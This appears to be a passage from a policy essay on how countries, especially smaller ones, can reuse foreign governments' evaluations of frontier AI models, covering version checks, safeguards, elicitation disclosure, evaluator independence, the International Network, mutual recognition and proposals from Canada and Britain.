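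The British institute assessed 30 models in roughly two years. At the same rate per person, a country with ten testers would finish one or two a year. This estimate is rough because the British staff also do research and build new tests, but most countries clearly can't test every model their people might use.

Computing time is often the cheapest part of an evaluation. Ten attempts at a simulated company attack cost about $850 with Opus 4.5. It costs much more to build the simulated network, hire people who understand weapons or hacking, and run an eight-week trial with 150 novices. Once one country has paid for these, it can test another model for relatively little, so it makes sense for other countries to use its results.

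### When a finding can be reused

Whether a country can rely on another's evaluation depends mostly on five conditions. The model it receives must be the same version that was tested, with the same safeguards. It must know how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities. The tests must cover threats and languages that matter locally, and the testers should have no stake in the result.

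**Checking that the version is the same.** A model's name is not enough to identify it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government testing bodies, tells evaluators to record the model's version and the company that served it. Two companies can offer the same open-weight model with materially different abilities, for example because one compresses the weights to save money. If a country downloads the weights itself, it can compare the files' digital fingerprints with those of the files that were tested.

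**The same safeguards.** If the provider changes its filters, a jailbreak test has to be repeated, but a result obtained with safeguards turned off remains useful.

**Disclosed elicitation.** The receiving country needs to know the testers' tools and budget, and which settings they tried and dropped. NAAIMES also recommends that evaluators adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another. Otherwise, they may fit the prompts to the test and overstate the model's ability.

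**Relevant threats and languages.** ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide by Canada's AI Safety Institute, asks evaluators to state which kind of user a test is meant to represent and which languages it uses.

**The evaluator should have no stake in the result.** The Canadian guide asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. The exporting government may also have a stake because it wants its companies to sell more, and a testing body that relies on voluntary access has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that grant it.

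The receiving country can guard against some of these problems by repeating a small part of the test. Suppose the original testers report that a model answers 80% of their questions correctly, and they share 50 of the questions. If the figure is accurate and the 50 are typical, the model will get between 34 and 45 of them right about 97% of the time. A score of 25 would suggest a different version, a faulty setup or a mistake in the original test. The check takes a few days, but it can't reveal a danger the original testers never looked for.

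The testing country may also withhold the details that matter most. The Canadian guide advises against publishing jailbreak methods or questions about weapons, but would let evaluators send them securely to trusted governments. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that the two institutes should share some kinds of information with their foreign counterparts, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. A country that isn't given these details may learn that a jailbreak exists but be unable to check whether it works in its own language.

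### What Kenya could take from a British test

Suppose Kenya had to decide how to treat Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight Chinese model that the British institute tested in December 2026. The table applies the conditions to the British findings.

| Question | Does the British answer carry over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model attack a small company's network? | Yes, as a minimum | The weights are the same everywhere, and an attacker can work in English |
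| Would it fail against a well-defended network? | Only weakly | It failed in 12 attempts, but better tools or a larger budget might succeed |
| Does it refuse to help with hacking? | Yes for the downloaded model, no for a local service with its own filters | It refused none of the British tasks, but a Kenyan reseller could block some requests |
| Would it help with fraud in Kiswahili, or with a biological weapon? | There is no answer to reuse | The British tests covered only hacking |
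| Is the risk tolerable? | No | Kenya has different networks, different losses and a different limit |

The British institute had little obvious reason to overrate the model. It did not need Moonshot, the developer, to give it access, because anyone could download the weights. It also reported that the model matched one from Anthropic, a company the institute relies on for early access.

Kenya could therefore skip the cyber ranges and spend its own testers' time on Kiswahili prompts, local resellers' filters and fraud against mobile payment users. It would still have to estimate the harm itself.

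Much less of an evaluation would carry over for a hosted model, because the developer can change its safeguards after testing. Within weeks of Fable 5's launch, for example, Anthropic had replaced part of the safeguards that British and American testers had attacked. In general, a finding that a model is dangerous is easier to reuse than a finding that it is safe, because someone else may succeed where the testers failed.

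### The International Network

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. China, home to the developers of the strongest open-weight models, is not a member.

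The Network's joint exercises help members find out why two teams get different results from the same model. In the first, American, British and Singaporean staff met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the model's answers and how long the answers could be. They also ran the tests on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company), to make it easier for countries to exchange tests. Later exercises took the same approach to translation, human and automated grading, and tests of AI agents. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, does not list the United States among the participants in the second exercise, and NAAIMES' own list for the third also omits it.

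In July 2026 the members met in Seoul as they completed their first best-practice guidance. It covers automated tests of a model's abilities, mostly with existing sets of questions. It excludes attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, trials of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. A country worried about determined misuse would therefore need more detailed standards for nearly every test it cares about. Members plan to work on agents next, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). According to the same page, France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to decide which results would change the decision, then start with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

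The Network can't compel a developer to provide a model, a member to share a result or any country to accept that result. Britain is a member, but in September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from British testers. The Network helps make tests comparable, but a member that wants early access to models still has to negotiate for it.

### Mutual recognition and what AI lacks

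Governments have formal ways to rely on each other's checks of products other than AI. Under a mutual recognition agreement, each country accepts certain tests or inspections by the other's approved bodies as if its own had done them, though it often keeps the final decision. The EU and the United States, for example, rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories but decide separately whether to approve a medicine. They signed the original agreement in 1998, yet the American regulator did not recognise the inspectors of every EU country until 2019.

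The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which covers the security of computer products, may be a better model for small countries. Some members issue certificates, while others only accept them. Since 2014, members have had to recognise certificates only for fairly basic levels of checking, unless they have agreed on a detailed standard for the kind of product being certified.

Recognition also depends on continued trust in the other regulator. The EU's aviation authority had relied heavily on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, it reviewed the aircraft itself before letting it fly again.

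Frontier AI has no certificate for other countries to recognise yet, because the EU, the United States and Britain do not formally approve models. Governments have not agreed on a pass mark either. Unlike a hosted model's filters, a certified aircraft part also stays the same until the manufacturer changes the design and tells the regulator.

There is also no established way to decide whose tests count. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for AI auditors and a separate body to oversee them, like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies. They divide audits into four levels of assurance and place today's best practice at the lowest. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two.

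Countries could begin more narrowly by agreeing to accept a cyber-range result from a named institute if the report gives the version, the settings and the changes that would invalidate the result. Each country would still decide for itself whether to admit the model. Christoph suggests that regulators outside the EU could also build on information the EU collects from providers, if it proves useful to them. The Commission would have to share some of that information, and companies will want to keep much of it confidential.

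### Certifying countries instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes tying market access to shared standards. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, rather than companies or models, by checking whether their laws and regulators hold AI developers to minimum standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.

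The proposal draws on existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments supervise their airlines. The Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks elsewhere become more cautious about dealing with them.

A country with AI developers would join to protect its access to foreign customers and chips. A receiving country would gain some assurance about foreign models without testing each one. The incentive to join grows with membership, since losing access to Europe, Japan and India would cost a developer far more than losing access to three small markets.

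The United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, could both refuse to join. The United States also controls much of the supply of advanced chips, so other countries can hardly threaten to cut off its supply. Supporters can reply that certification requires less of a powerful state than international inspection would, because its own regulators would examine its companies and protect their secrets. That might make membership acceptable, but only if importing countries acted together.

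Even then, a certificate would show that a country supervises its developers adequately, not that a particular model is safe enough for another country. An import ban would do little to keep out weights that anyone can download, and a ban based on a model's origin could face the trade law objections described earlier.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's proposal would centralize more of the evaluation work. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, told other G7 governments in September 2026 that an international "technology stability board" would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney compared it to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries created in 2009 after the financial crisis. On 3 December, Solomon said the board needed to be set up very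 quickly, according to Karadeglija's *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent* (2026).

A small country would share in evaluations it could not afford alone. Developers might also prefer one demanding test to 20 national ones, especially if each government wanted access to the weights. Uuk reports that the civil society groups behind November's open letter want the EU to support the board.

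The comparison with finance has limits. The Financial Stability Board coordinates national regulators and recommends standards, but it does not inspect banks or license their products, and its decisions are not legally binding. A body that tests unreleased models would need access that only developers can grant, and exporting governments can block that access. In September, 20 countries, including Canada, called at the United Nations for stronger oversight of AI, while the United States rejected regulation, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

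The board could start without the United States. Its members could test open-weight models, agree on common standards and require an evaluation for access to their markets. That requirement would give American developers a reason to take part, but Canada has not said that it wants members to impose it. The EU hopes that Trump's weaker position after the midterm elections will make a global agreement easier, though Commission President Ursula von der Leyen cautioned that this would take time.

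### Britain's Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. It would have four principles: people must be able to control AI systems and step in when they go wrong; developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should benefit the public and be kept from "bad actors".

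As described so far, the compact does not make market access depend on these principles. Countries could do that through their own laws, for instance by requiring an independent check that meets a common standard. For now, the incentives are a say in the standards and help from Britain's testing institute, whose expertise Burnham has offered to other countries. Unlike the International Network, the G20 includes both the United States and China.

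That breadth is also a weakness, because the G20 works by consensus and cannot force members to carry out what they agree to. A text that the United States and China both accept may be too vague to help a ministry decide on a particular model. It may also come late. Burnham himself said that waiting for the November 2027 summit would be too slow, according to Reuters' *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

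Britain is responding by starting the technical work now. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. If those standards specify what to test and what result is good enough, any country could write them into its own rules or contracts without waiting for a compact. It could also accept Britain's offer of expertise straight away, and ask for the settings and test questions it needs to check a result itself.
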